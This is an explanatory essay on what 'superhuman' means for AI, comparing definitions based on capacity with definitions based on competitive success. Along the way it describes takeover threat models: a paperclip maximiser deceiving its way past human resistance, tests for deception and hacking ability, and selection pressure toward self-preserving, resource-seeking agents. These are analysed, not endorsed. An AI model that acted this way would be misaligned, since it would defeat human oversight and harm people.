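# Is an AI superhuman if it outcompetes people but lacks human-style creativity?

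## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters call a machine superhuman when it surpasses people. This is easy to judge in chess, because a game has a winner. For a machine that acts in many fields, writers have to specify what it must surpass people at, and they have done so in two broad ways. Some look at results, and call a machine superhuman if it takes more of the money, customers or territory than people do. Others require it to have the abilities people have, including the ability to make art, to a higher degree.

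An imaginary machine competes for money and resources against individuals, companies and governments, and wins every time. It out-trades investment funds, undercuts rival suppliers and outbids everyone for land and electricity. It also writes novels and paints pictures on request, but nobody values them. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the machine is superhuman, because they mean different things by the word.

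### Good's machine and Bostrom's superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers still quote this early definition. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This argument depends only on skill at designing machines. A machine with no gift for poetry could start the process, yet it would not meet Good's definition if writing poetry is an intellectual activity. In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good gives machines the advantage in speed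 and accuracy at routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later presented Good's machine as a case of "superhuman intelligence" in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He also distinguished superhuman intellect from wealth, writing that without such an intellect, technical progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

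The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in "practically every field". Among these fields he counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community. This exclusion matters for the imaginary machine because it shows that outcompeting people is not enough to meet Bostrom's definition. A large company beats any one shopkeeper in a contest for customers, but it is not a superintelligence in his sense.

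In 2009, Bostrom still counted creativity as part of intelligence. His short contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* used the word "intelligence" for a whole range of mental capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a shorter definition. As quoted in Sotos (2021), *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, an intellect qualifies if it thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition names no domains, and "virtually all" allows exceptions. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, illustrated it with a diagram in which a superintelligence exceeds people in 17 of 20 domains. He contrasted this with what he calls a savant, a system far better than people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how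 proteins fold.

The 2014 wording allows painting and fiction to be among the exceptions, so the imaginary machine might qualify. It might also qualify under Bostrom's older wording, because "practically every field" allows exceptions too and the creativity he named is scientific. Good's "all" is stricter. Bostrom's older wording is still in use. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Superintelligence*, by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala and last updated in December 2024, gives it as the definition.

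### Which humans the machine has to beat

A claim that a machine surpasses people is incomplete until someone says which people. This is easy to overlook in chess, because the best programs outplay typical and top players alike. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one. A typical serious player is rated near 1500, the best human near 2840 and the best programs near 3700. If the human and computer ratings are treated as a single scale, the best human could expect less than one point from a hundred games against the best program. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by the standard of other humans.

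In 2017, researchers at Stanford published CheXNet, a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They compared it with four radiologists, a very small sample, and it did better than three of them. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so CheXNet was better at the task than nearly everyone, but not better than the best expert tested. Whether it was superhuman depends on whether the baseline is the average person, the average specialist or the best specialist. It may also depend on whether the baseline includes radiologists who have retired or died.

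Cost raises a similar difficulty. Late in 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid online worker scores about 64%. But it used roughly $3,000 of computing on each puzzle, while a person costs about $5. At that price o3 was too expensive to compete with people, so a writer who cares about competition would have judged it differently from one who cares about ability. Prices have fallen sharply since then, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, has verified a Gemini model at 98% for $0.52 a puzzle.

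The baseline can also be a group. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a machine at roughly the level of the median individual on most mental tasks. They reserve ASI (artificial superintelligence) for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks, which excludes systems that excel only in a single domain, such as game playing or protein prediction. The report's example of this scale is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

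That last clause includes a date because human performance rises over time as people get better tools and textbooks. At the extreme, people could build an ASI, use it to solve the task, and claim the result as a human one. Limiting people to the tools of 2010 rules this out. Genewein and colleagues also considered a test on which a machine is an ASI once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its results. They set it aside, partly because it makes it easy to forget that humans would still have to direct the machine towards results they find worthwhile.

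Scope and baseline can vary separately. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an expert survey from the early 2010s posted in 2025, asked about machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The baseline is the highest possible for individuals, but the scope is only most professions, so a machine could meet this standard and still be useless as a novelist. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine within two years of human-level machines existing, and a 75% chance within thirty.

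Whether a machine counts as creative depends heavily on whom it is compared with. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden recalls the computer scientist Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy". Critics commit it when they say that AI has failed because it cannot match the heights of human intelligence, since most people cannot match them either. Boden applies the warning to art, where a machine that cannot equal Shakespeare may still equal most people. The imaginary machine falls short even of everyday creativity, because nobody values anything it makes. Boden's example of everyday creativity is a new song for a sleepy baby, which someone values.

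### What natural selection needs

The idea of outcompeting people owes a good deal to evolutionary biology, where competition has a fairly exact meaning. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes the usual summary, three principles from the geneticist Richard Lewontin in 1970: individuals differ from one another, they survive and reproduce at different rates depending on those differences and on their environment, and offspring resemble their parents.

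The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses wolves as an example. Suppose some wolves in a pack have longer legs, catch more prey as a result, raise more pups, and pass the long legs on. After enough generations, most wolves have long legs. This would not happen if all the wolves started with legs of the same length, if leg length depended only on diet and so wasn't inherited, or if long-legged wolves raised no more pups than the others.

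The longer legs must also be the reason for the extra pups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that knowing some variants reproduce faster than others doesn't tell us whether the trait caused the difference. If a rockfall kills the short-legged wolves, long legs become more common by chance, which biologists call drift. Similarly, a machine that has grown rich may have won because of what it can do, or because its owner held the right licence at the right time.

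Lewontin's conditions do not require genes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies them to technologies, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses examples including languages and cars. Car designs differ in their engines and bodies, and manufacturers build on earlier blueprints. Reliable or economical designs sell more, although regulation can change which ones do well. Similarly, AI agents differ in their algorithms and training data, and developers adapt new versions from old ones. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving are more likely to replace people and other AIs.

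In biology, a type's fitness is the rate at which it is expected to leave copies or descendants in a given environment. A trait raises fitness only if it leads to more of them. Song helps a bird if it attracts a mate, and elegance helps a car if buyers pay for it. Otherwise these traits add nothing to fitness and may lower it. Fitness also depends on the environment. A machine that makes worthless art could have high fitness where nobody pays for art and low fitness where art is most of what people buy. Money adds to a machine's fitness only if somebody, or the machine itself, spends it on more copies.

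### What creativity means

Psychologists most often define a creative idea as one that is new and works, according to *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2019). Boden adds surprise in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, where she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. In her account, value takes many forms, including usefulness, beauty and simplicity. She also thinks we should ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative.

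Boden uses "new" in two senses. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is not H-creative, because Shakespeare made the comparison first, but it was still imaginative. Boden thinks P-creativity is what psychology has to explain, since every historical first was also new to its maker.

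She distinguishes three ways of producing a creative idea:

- Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. The link has to make sense to someone. A computer can pair ideas at random for ever, and almost none of the pairs will be interesting.
- Exploration finds new things within an existing style, such as a school of painting or a branch of chemistry. Most professional artists and scientists spend most of their time on it.
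- Transformation changes the rules of the style, so that people can think what they could not think before. Chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring.

Computer programs were producing art and inventions long before language models. Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON explored its own style well enough that galleries, including the Tate, exhibited its work. Cohen said that he was a first-class colourist but AARON was a world-class one. In the 1980s an AI program designed a three-dimensional chip that earned a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person.

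Many people deny that any such performance is real creativity. According to Boden, they argue that the creativity belongs to the programmer, that the machine is not conscious and has no values by which to judge its work, and that art is communication between human beings. She treats this as a philosophical question with no clear answer, separate from the factual question of what computers can produce.

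Her definition covers both sonnets and vacuum cleaners, which is too broad for discussing the imaginary machine, so we need two narrower terms. Problem-solving novelty means finding new solutions that work, whatever process produced them. Examples include the patented chip and the faster ways of multiplying matrices that Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent achievements, along with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. Human-style creativity means making new and valued things, especially art, as people do: from experience, with intent and for an audience. We can judge problem-solving novelty by examining the solution, but to judge human-style creativity we also have to ask where the work came from and whom it was for. Gallery visitors, for example, liked AARON's pictures whether or not it had any experience to draw on. The imaginary machine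 may show a lot of problem-solving novelty, in trading tactics or factory design, without any human-style creativity.

### Success definitions and capacity definitions

On a success definition, an AI is superhuman if it can outcompete people for resources, customers or control. On a capacity definition, it is superhuman only if it exceeds people in a stated list of human abilities, such as creativity. Good and Bostrom both gave capacity definitions with very long lists.

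Definitions of AGI divide in a similar way. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the best-known ones into three clusters. "Cognitive Mirrors" measure a machine against the breadth of the human mind, "Economic Engines" measure it by practical and economic value, and "Adaptive Generalists" emphasize how well it learns in open-ended settings. OpenAI's definition, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", belongs with the economic ones, but it is not quite a success definition. A success definition depends on who ends up with the customers, and a machine could do every paid job better than people and still lose the customers to a human firm with better contracts or a friendlier regulator.

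Each kind has an intuition behind it. In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imaginary dodos trust that their strong beaks must somehow defeat big human brains. Sotos observes that the smallpox virus, which has no intelligence, brought down the Aztecs.

Both kinds of definition still need a baseline, meaning the people the AI is compared with. If an AI took business from every solo trader in London but lost to a bank, a success definition would need a rule for whether the bank counts as "people". For a capacity definition that includes painting, the baseline could be the portrait artists of Leicester Square or Picasso.

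## Deciding what the word "superhuman" is for

How people define "superhuman" depends largely on why they need the word. A writer worried about extinction wants a name for the machines that could cause it, while a philosopher worried about how people see themselves wants the word to stay close to what people are like. Both have good reasons for what they include and leave out.

### Machines that can outwit us

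The essay *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* appeared in about 2012 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. Its author had been writing about AIs that far outdo people in all areas, but this was a shortcut, and he or she wanted a better description of the machines that could transform or end human life. To find one, the author takes the features people usually mention and looks for machines that lack them but would still matter.

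A machine that is about to cure ageing, or to turn the solar system into computing hardware, matters a great deal whether or not it is conscious. Resemblance to people is not the important thing either. The world already had seven billion human minds, and a few artificial ones would only continue existing trends, although copies that needed far fewer resources than people could upset the whole economy. Nor does a machine have to be able to improve itself. One that engineers built far above the human level would count as superhuman even if it could never improve, whereas one that improved itself but got stuck below the human level would not.

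The author tests Good's definition in the same way. Meeting it is sufficient to end the human era, since a machine that did so certainly could. But it is not necessary. The author imagines a machine that far surpasses people at everything except cooking fine cuisine, and it could still cure cancer, conquer the earth or turn everybody into paper clips. The machine in a later example lacks more human abilities. Its goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and it tricks its way past all human resistance and converts the solar system without understanding how to make cheesecake or why the comedian Benny Hill is funny.

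The same reasoning applies to painting and fiction. If a machine can defeat us without some ability, its lack of that ability won't protect us. This assumes that the missing ability is separate from the ones the machine uses to defeat us. That is easier to accept for cheesecake than for Benny Hill's comedy, because a machine that has to deceive people needs to predict their reactions, and if it can't tell what they find funny, it may be bad at predicting other things about them.

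The author thinks formal measures don't help much. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal intelligence measure, which scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Nobody can compute this measure, so we can't use the average person's score, say 3.1, as the threshold for worrying about a machine. Even if we could, a higher score would only show that the machine is smarter by that measure. The author instead judges a machine by whether it is able and motivated to outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs.

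This is narrower than a success definition. It excludes an airport monorail, which will take you to Terminal 2 even if you want to go to Terminal 1. It also excludes a virus, which may harm us as it reproduces, perhaps until nobody is left. Neither pursues complex goals in complex environments. To count as superhuman, a machine has to win by out-thinking its opponents. The imaginary machine qualifies if it beats investment funds by trading more cleverly than they do. If it won because its owner held the only licence, it would meet a success definition but not this one.

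We also need to know who "us" is. *When Machines Improve Machines* repeats an example from the technologist Ramez Naam, who describes the chipmaker Intel as an existing superintelligence, meaning something extremely good at achieving its goals. Intel could probably outwit any one of its customers, but it could not outwit everyone else in the world combined. The essay talks about conquering the earth, which suggests that "us" means everyone combined.

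As a definition of intelligence, the outwitting test leaves out some important things, including breadth. The essay quotes Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", and outwitting people is only one goal among many. A machine that could only deceive negotiators and break into computers might pass the test but be useless for medicine or engineering. We would be right to fear it, but we might hesitate to call it more intelligent than we are.

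The word "motivated" creates another problem, which dropping the word solves. Suppose two machines have the same design and skills, but one has hostile goals and the other wants only to do what people want. Only the hostile machine fits the main criterion. The author accepts that the two need not differ in architecture, and includes very helpful machines as a secondary interest. But intelligence is an ability, and a machine shouldn't gain or lose it when its goals change.

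Even then, the test depends on the opponents. The same machine might outwit humanity if people are careless and fail if they are careful, so better computer security could stop it from counting as superhuman without changing the machine. That makes sense for estimating risk, since the risk really has fallen, but less sense for describing the machine.

If the test for a superhuman AI is whether it can and wants to outwit us, then the claim that superhuman AI is dangerous is nearly true by definition. People can then disagree only about whether anyone can build such a machine, and when.

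### "Human, but more so"

Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, starts from the ordinary meaning of the word in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She takes "superhuman" to mean "human, but more so". A superhuman being has the powers people have and some others besides, or has human powers to a higher degree. Cheetahs and aeroplanes travel faster than any runner, yet nobody calls them superhuman. Superman can fly like a rocket and move heavy things like a forklift, but in Vallor's view he is superhuman because he also loves, grieves, hopes and doubts, and does so more intensely than we do.

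This is a fair description of how people use the word for a whole being, but they use it more loosely for a performance. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom as writing that many machines and animals already perform "at superhuman levels in narrow domains". His examples include bats, which interpret sonar better than people do, but he did not mean that a bat is superhuman. Vallor similarly distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman. The imaginary machine is plainly superhuman at competing, but people disagree about whether it is superhuman as a whole.

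Vallor would not call an AI superhuman for outcompeting people, even if it wrote novels everybody loved. She thinks that anyone who treats making a work of art, or playing with a child, as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong. In her view, present systems feel nothing, so a novel-writing machine like them would still lack experience, which matters most to her. Her capacity definition also includes creativity, but it is stricter than those of Good and Bostrom because they did not require feelings.

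Vallor mainly objects to defining intelligence by tasks. AGI used to mean a machine equivalent to a human mind, and IBM still describes the goal as a machine with self-aware consciousness. OpenAI's definition covers only economically valuable work, which leaves out everything people do that has no market price. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI on his website as AI that outperforms people "on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asks whether everything people do is a task. If beating people at a task is enough, she points out, then machines have been superhuman since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could. Bengio's definition would exclude Colossus only because it had a single task.

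At a machine learning conference in September 2023, she asked Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. By her account, he interrupted to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. He then asked why a machine that works on silicon should be unable to perform any of the computations that a brain does. He returned to her question later in the session, and she thought he was looking for common ground. The essay gives only her side of the exchange, and she says she remains unsure what he really believes.

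The reply attributed to Bengio is about what machines could do. Vallor doubts that brains are computers, but she allows that the idea is at least conceivable. If it is correct, someone may one day build a machine that loves and grieves, and that machine could be superhuman even by her definition. That possibility doesn't make a machine that does neither superhuman. Even if brains are machines, it doesn't follow that every machine that outperforms a brain at many tasks has everything a brain has. Bengio and Vallor seem to have been answering different questions, and she came away thinking that they disagreed more about human beings than about AI.

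Rejecting the word "superhuman" does not make AI any less dangerous. Vallor agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to put powerful and unpredictable AI systems into critical infrastructure and defence, and that governments urgently need to control them better, but she thinks people can argue for this without the word. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make the complementary point that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. They cite chess programs, which pursue a goal very effectively but presumably feel nothing about it.

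Her claim about harm is harder to assess. She thinks that calling mindless machines superhuman gradually teaches people to see themselves as slow, inefficient machines. When she tells audiences that ChatGPT only generates likely sequences of words, someone usually answers, in all seriousness, "But so are we". Companies advertise AI as "your child's superhuman tutor" while American children's love of reading is at its lowest for decades. These observations fit her view but do not show that the word is responsible. By her own account, employers treated workers as replaceable machines throughout the industrial age.

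One of Vallor's examples suggests that the effect could go the other way. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 about a revival of cooking after the microwave oven arrived. Once a machine could heat dinner in minutes, people began to value skilled cooking more, as something creative that they did together. Borgmann and Vallor see cooking as one of the things that would make the earth worth keeping, whereas the LessWrong essay uses it as an example of an ability a machine can lack and still conquer the earth.

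### Doubts about a single scale

Both essays assume that it makes sense to call something more or less than human. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, denies this for intelligence. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, we could rank parrots, octopuses, squirrels and gorillas from least to most intelligent, but nobody has found such an order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but in other ways its mind is dim compared with ours. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of thinking, just as engineers produced a new kind of flying by bolting propellers to fixed wings. He would call the results "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

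Whether the imaginary machine beats people overall depends on how we combine its scores on different abilities. Suppose we score people and the machine from 0 to 10 on competing and making art. In this made-up example, people get 5 for each, while the machine gets 9 for competing and 2 for art. If competing counts for a share *w* of the overall score and art counts for the rest, the machine scores 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 7*w*, and people always score 5. The machine comes out ahead if *w* is more than 3/7, or about 43%, so someone who gives art 60% of the weight will put people ahead. Someone who thinks a serious failing should determine the overall score might count only the lower of the two numbers, in which case people win by 5 to 2.

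The scores don't determine which method to use, so Kelly is right to that extent. But if we raise the machine's art score from 2 to 6, it beats people at both abilities, and the choice of weights no longer matters. Having several dimensions makes a comparison impossible only when each side is better at something. Good's definition avoids the problem by requiring the machine to be better at everything, so a single failing, even in cooking, disqualifies it.

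Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do. He compares thinking with physical work, where two centuries of industry have produced no single machine that beats an average person at every task. The comparison is shaky because a single piece of software can already translate, calculate and write, whereas nobody can reprogram a forklift to thread a needle.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of both. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, and so many ways to group and weight them, any single score will be arbitrary. If one method gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible method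 will always give a very different answer.

They are also suspicious of using people as the standard. People learn languages easily, but they struggle with abstract logic and have small working memories. Most human plans fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They suggest that complaining that a chess computer cannot find its way to city hall is a little like a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in its environment. They still think chess computers are narrower than people by almost any reasonable measure, and object only to defining general ability by the particular things people are good at.

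Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the usual progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, outwardly if it acts as we do and inwardly if it uses the same mental processes. AI is the strangest intelligence people have met, so we should expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier might label a huge range of pictures correctly but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics cite such errors as evidence that the classifier understands nothing, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being immune to them.

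A system can fail bizarrely at one task and still have general intelligence, or score high on an IQ test without having broad abilities. So the imaginary machine's worthless paintings are weak evidence that it is stupid, and its trading profits are weak evidence that it could run a hospital.

The distinction between inward and outward familiarity also helps with art. Suppose a machine's paintings moved people as much as a great painter's do, but the machine made them by a process that involved no experience or intent. Its art would be outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. The machine would meet a capacity definition that requires only valued pictures, but not one that requires human-style creativity.

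People who warn about AI largely agree that its abilities will be uneven. *The Problem*, a text about the dangers of superintelligence, advises readers not to think in terms of "human-level" AI. It predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range. So rejecting a single scale of ability is not, by itself, a reason to stop worrying. An AI and people can still compete, and one side can still win, however many dimensions ability has. If an AI took control of people's electricity supply, it would help them little to know that the AI was merely different from them.

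Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal of the field with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it is capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They regard long lists of tests as hopeless because there is always another skill to test. They also think comparing systems with people is the wrong way to track progress. For instance, a program that improves by playing against itself can pass the human level without imitating a person.

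They prefer adaptation to breadth for two reasons. First, resources are finite. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a specialist will usually do better at its own task. In their words, the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". Second, they argue that people are specialists too, but don't notice because people can't see their own blind spots.

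Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disputed the second reason in December 2025, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, since a brain might be general in principle but specialised in practice. People compete with machines under these practical limits.

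The definition still requires the system to be able to exceed people at any task they can do, including painting and writing fiction. The imaginary machine's present bad novels would not matter if it could learn to write better ones than anybody, but otherwise it would fail. Goldfeder and colleagues also give a looser version, which covers only "anything important that we can do". A machine that could never learn to paint might pass this one if painting is unimportant. They leave open how to decide what is important or useful, but mention economic value and agreement within society as possibilities. These could lead to opposite conclusions about poetry.

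They also don't consider whether a system experiences anything, because they know of no test for it that could guide engineers. Experience is the part of being human that Vallor cares about most. Her definition may be closer to the ordinary meaning of "superhuman", but researchers can measure whether a system meets theirs.

### What depends on the word

To find out whether a quarrel over a definition is merely verbal, we can stop using the word and see whether any disagreement is left. Without the word "superhuman", the LessWrong author and Vallor can agree on the imaginary machine's record and agree that it feels nothing and may be dangerous. They would still disagree about what deserves attention. The rest of the dispute depends on what people want to do with the answer.

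For safety, the word "superhuman" matters only if somebody attaches a consequence to it. A company might promise, for example, to keep its systems away from power grids once they become superhuman. Under Vallor's definition, it could keep connecting them indefinitely as long as they had no feelings. Under the outwitting test, it would have to stop much sooner, but the surest evidence that a machine can outwit humanity is that it has already done so. The company would therefore need to test for abilities that contribute to outwitting people, such as deception and breaking into computers. A promise that named those abilities would work better and would not need the word "superhuman".

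Some people who write about AI risk have taken this approach. They noticed others using "superintelligence" for systems that are better than most people at some tasks, such as coding, and worse at others. One response is to defend the older meaning, and another is to give the most dangerous machines a clumsier name that nobody will want to use in marketing. The proposed name is "overwhelming superintelligence", for an AI so much more capable than people that it could out-think all of humanity together. People could then keep using "superintelligence" for moderately superhuman systems, and discuss how to control them without seeming to talk about the end of the world.

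Critics of the new term reply that whether a machine overwhelms us depends on our defences as well as on its intelligence. A system not much cleverer than people might still take over if nobody were guarding against it, so some prefer the term "takeover-capable" AI, which describes the danger without making a claim about the machine's intelligence. A separate objection is that machines people could not control should not be put in the same category as machines that could build uncontrollable ones, because the two call for different precautions. None of these terms covers artistic ability, and nobody in the discussion seems to object to that.

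A law needs more precision than a forum does. If a statute restricted "superhuman AI" without defining the term, the makers of the imaginary machine could cite its paintings in court as evidence that the law didn't apply. Legislators could avoid this by listing the abilities or effects they want to control. They might need a different list to decide whether a machine has rights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that people may value intelligence partly because, in people and animals, it tends to accompany sentience or membership in a moral community. In a strange intelligence it might not. A machine could outwit everyone and have no interests for a law to protect, while a much less capable machine might be able to suffer.

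When people use "superhuman" to express esteem, their disagreement is about more than words. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example. Calling someone intelligent describes what they can do and also suggests that it is worth doing. A definition of AGI therefore involves a choice about which abilities are valuable, even when people present it as a technical matter.

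A definition that counts only paid work treats unpaid work as less valuable, and one that leaves out physical tasks ranks mental skills above manual ones. A proposal from Google DeepMind researchers leaves out physical tasks, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find odd because those tasks are no harder to test. The DeepMind researchers set out only to provide a common language for comparing systems, but they also argued that tests should cover things people value for non-economic reasons, even if those are harder to measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people who make such choices to say so openly, and they want more people to help make them, since large companies now make most of them. They do not regard the choices themselves as mistakes.

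"Superhuman" carries even more praise than "intelligent", so the choice to use it matters more. Calling the imaginary machine superhuman without qualification suggests that competing matters most about people, or at least that art matters little. Vallor would disagree with anyone who sincerely believes this, about human life as well as about the word. Someone who only wants to warn others about the machine can call it superhuman at competing, or capable of taking over, without taking a position on how much esteem it deserves.

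## Judging success as natural selection would

Biologists can compare long-legged and short-legged wolves by asking which kind leaves more descendants, without deciding which is the better animal. We can similarly judge the success of machines and people by watching whether each side's share of the world's resources rises or falls, regardless of what each side is like.

### How shares change

Researchers who model evolution often use the replicator equation:

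d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the total held by competing type *i*, a number between 0 and 1, and the left-hand side is the rate at which that share changes over time, *t*. On the right, *f*ᵢ is the type's fitness, expressed as a growth rate, and *f̄* is the average fitness of all the types, weighted by share. A type gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly, even if there is more of it every year.

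Suppose machines run 1% of all resources and people run the other 99%. The machine-run resources grow by 20% a year and the human-run resources by 3%, or about 0.182 and 0.030 as continuous growth rates. At first the average growth rate, weighted by holdings, is 0.031 because people run nearly everything, so the machines' share rises by 0.01 × (0.182 − 0.031), or about 0.15 percentage points a year. When machines run half of everything, the average is 0.106 and their share rises by 3.8 points a year, about 25 times as fast, although neither side's growth rate has changed.

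If all resources at the start add up to 100 units, the figures are as follows.

| Year | Human-run holdings | Machine-run holdings | Machines' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 133 | 6 | 4% |
| 20 | 179 | 38 | 18% |
| 30 | 240 | 237 | 50% |
| 40 | 323 | 1,470 | 82% |
| 60 | 583 | 56,348 | 99% |

After about 30 years, machines hold half of the total, and human holdings have grown about 2.4-fold. After 60 years, people have nearly six times what they started with, but that is 1% of the total.

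The example assumes that growth rates stay the same for 60 years, which is unlikely. If machine-run businesses earn their money by selling to people, their growth may slow as people's share of the total shrinks. Suppose their growth starts at 20% and falls by 0.2 percentage points for every point of share they gain. Once they held 86% of the total, they would grow by 3%, the same as everyone else, and people would keep the remaining 14% indefinitely. Fast early growth therefore doesn't show that a type will end up with everything.

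### Losing share and losing everything

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two senses in which one type can outcompete another. In absolute displacement, the winners gradually obtain all the losers' resources and the losers die out, which is how competition between organisms typically ends. In relative displacement, the losers survive, and their numbers may not fall, but they make up a shrinking share of the population and control a shrinking share of its wealth.

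The table shows relative displacement. Even by year 60, the machines have not outcompeted people if that means ruining them. If it means taking share from them, the machines arguably did so in year 30, when they passed half, or had been doing so since the first year. A definition of success has to specify which kind of displacement it means and, if relative, how far people's share must fall.

The two kinds are harder to separate when some resources are in fixed supply. Total wealth in the example grows almost fivefold in 30 years, but the amount of land stays the same. If the price of land keeps pace with total wealth, people whose holdings have grown 2.4-fold can afford more computers but only about half as much land as before. The imaginary machine that outbids everyone for land and electricity could displace people absolutely in those two markets even while their bank balances went up.

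Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the universal intelligence measure, describes a physical version of this contrast in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). In an "inward" explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, while in an "outward" one, computers take up more and more matter. People could live alongside an inward explosion, but in an outward one they would soon be competing for resources. Because they would lose, he thinks their only option would probably be to flee, which would not work for long.

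Bostrom doubts that a side losing share could keep what it has, because a much more productive group could take the rest by force or by getting governments to pass laws in its favour. But he doesn't think extinction is certain. Unlike plants, people and machines could negotiate and form alliances across the two sides, and some people might end up in the winning coalition with a permanent guarantee of safety. He allows that property-owning robots with no feelings could even leave people better off, if the robots increased total resources enough to make up for people's smaller share. He would still regard people's loss of share as a disaster if the winners used up resources that could have gone to beings capable of enjoying life.

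### Survival as "a key trait of intelligence"

In his article, Hutter also argues for connecting this kind of success with intelligence. He imagines a society of software agents that share a limited supply of computing power. Agents whose goal is to acquire more of it tend to get more than agents with other goals. The successful agents spread and the others perish, until most of the population has the goal of competing for resources. These agents refrain from hostility only when doing so is in their own interest. Adding computing power doesn't end the competition, because the agents soon use it up. Hutter concludes that in such a world, the ability to survive and replicate is "a key trait of intelligence".

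The argument is strong as a prediction about goals. A few resource-seekers in a mixed population are enough to start the process, so nobody has to design a whole society of them. The argument is weaker as an account of intelligence, because a trait can spread without being part of intelligence. Hutter himself gives the counterexample of bacteria, which survive and replicate very well but are not very intelligent.

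Counting resources instead of copies doesn't help much. Plants capture far more sunlight than people do, and nobody concludes that grass has outwitted us.

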